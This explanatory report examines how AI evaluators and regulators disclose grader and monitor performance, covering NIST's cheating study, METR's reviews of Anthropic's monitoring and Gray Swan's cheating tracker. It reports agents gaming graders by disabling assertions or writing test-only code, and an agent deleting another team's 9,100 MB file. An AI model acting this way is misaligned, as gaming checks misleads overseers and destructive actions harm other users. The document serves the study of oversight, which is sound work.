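| Regime | Readable rule | Documented performance | Reproducible scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | Not required of the table, though experts review its goals and assumptions | Required, in comparison with TCAS | Possible with the standard table |
| DO-330 | Source code review only at the stricter levels | Required, against written requirements | Supported by fixed versions and repeatable tests |
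| FDA test | The professional can review the basis, not necessarily the whole calculation | Recommended, including results of clinical studies | No specific demand |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Users can interpret the output | Required, with declared accuracy | Logs required, but not identical scores |

### What AI evaluators disclose

AI evaluators have guidance on disclosure but few binding rules. NIST based its advice on its own search for cheating by agents. It distinguishes solution contamination, where an agent finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't have looked, from grader gaming, where an agent exploits a gap in the automated scoring. Some agents gamed the grader by disabling a program's assertions or writing code that worked only for the tests.

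NIST encourages evaluators to share transcripts, which would let outsiders score the runs themselves. If commercial secrecy or a private benchmark prevents this, evaluators can still share the settings they used and explain how they reviewed the transcripts for cheating. The guidance is mainly about documentation and doesn't favour readable graders over learned ones.

In its own study, NIST searched the transcripts with an automated tool, and people checked every case of successful cheating that it reported. NIST warns that the tool may have missed others and that its figures show only what the tool detected, not how often each model cheats. Checking only the flagged runs can't reveal how many cases the tool missed. Suppose reviewers also read 200 randomly chosen runs from 5,000 that the tool had passed, and found no cheating. They could be 95% confident that the cheating rate among the 5,000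 was below about 1.5%, which would still allow up to 75 missed cases.

The UK's AISI partly checked its judge by running it on cheating that staff had found by hand. It also publishes Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, which can log each answer with the grader's verdict and explanation. Evaluators who use Inspect can share these logs with little extra work, although they may still need to keep the test questions private.

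Laboratories disclose most about graders when they release a benchmark. OpenAI published HealthBench, its set of medical conversations, in 2025 with the rubrics, the grading prompt and a comparison between the model grader and doctors. Outsiders can rerun the grader or dispute a criterion. They can't do this with most internal monitors. Developers also have a reason to withhold a misuse filter's exact threshold, since attackers could use it to test how far they can go. Publishing the filter's error rates at that threshold would give attackers much less information.

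### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

An outside reviewer can sometimes see material that the public can't. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, partly because automated monitors examine how the models behave inside the company. An appendix describes these monitors, their limitations and how Anthropic evaluated them.

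In October, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

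The public could read Anthropic's description of the monitors but not those examples. The reviewers could read the examples, but they relied only on the internal report and called their work relatively lightweight. They could therefore find weaknesses in the documentation, but they couldn't score a fresh set of transcripts and compare the results with Anthropic's, which is how an auditor would normally measure a monitor's errors.

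Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions and that its comments didn't change any of their conclusions. Readers have to take this on trust, but without the statement they couldn't have known whether something important was missing.

METR had better terms for its second review, which covered a different section of the same report. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had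 already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An outsider's evidence can therefore depend heavily on the terms of access, even when the company and the report are the same.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker makes its results public but withholds its test questions so that they don't end up in training data, where models could learn the answers. In early December it covered 17 benchmarks and had 78 reports on individual models. Gray Swan also publishes the data behind its charts, a methodology, an independence policy and a list of changes, and provides a way to report errors.

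Outsiders can check the arithmetic and see when a figure changes, but they can't rerun the private scenarios or settle every dispute about what should count as cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Readers might disagree about whether this was cheating or carelessness, and the answer could depend on details of the instructions.

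The number of runs also matters. Faisal reports that the test repeats each variant of its 25 scenarios five times, which makes at least 125 runs. There must be more, because some models' scores, such as 1.1%, aren't multiples of 0.8%, the rate for one case in 125. Even with 500 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% would come from about four cases of cheating, so a few mistaken verdicts could change the order of the models at the top.

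People may draw large conclusions from small numbers. Cawley (2026), for example, covered the results under the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. An evaluator could support such conclusions without publishing its questions. It could let an independent reviewer rescore a random sample of runs, including ones the grader had passed, and publish how often the reviewer and the grader disagreed in each direction.
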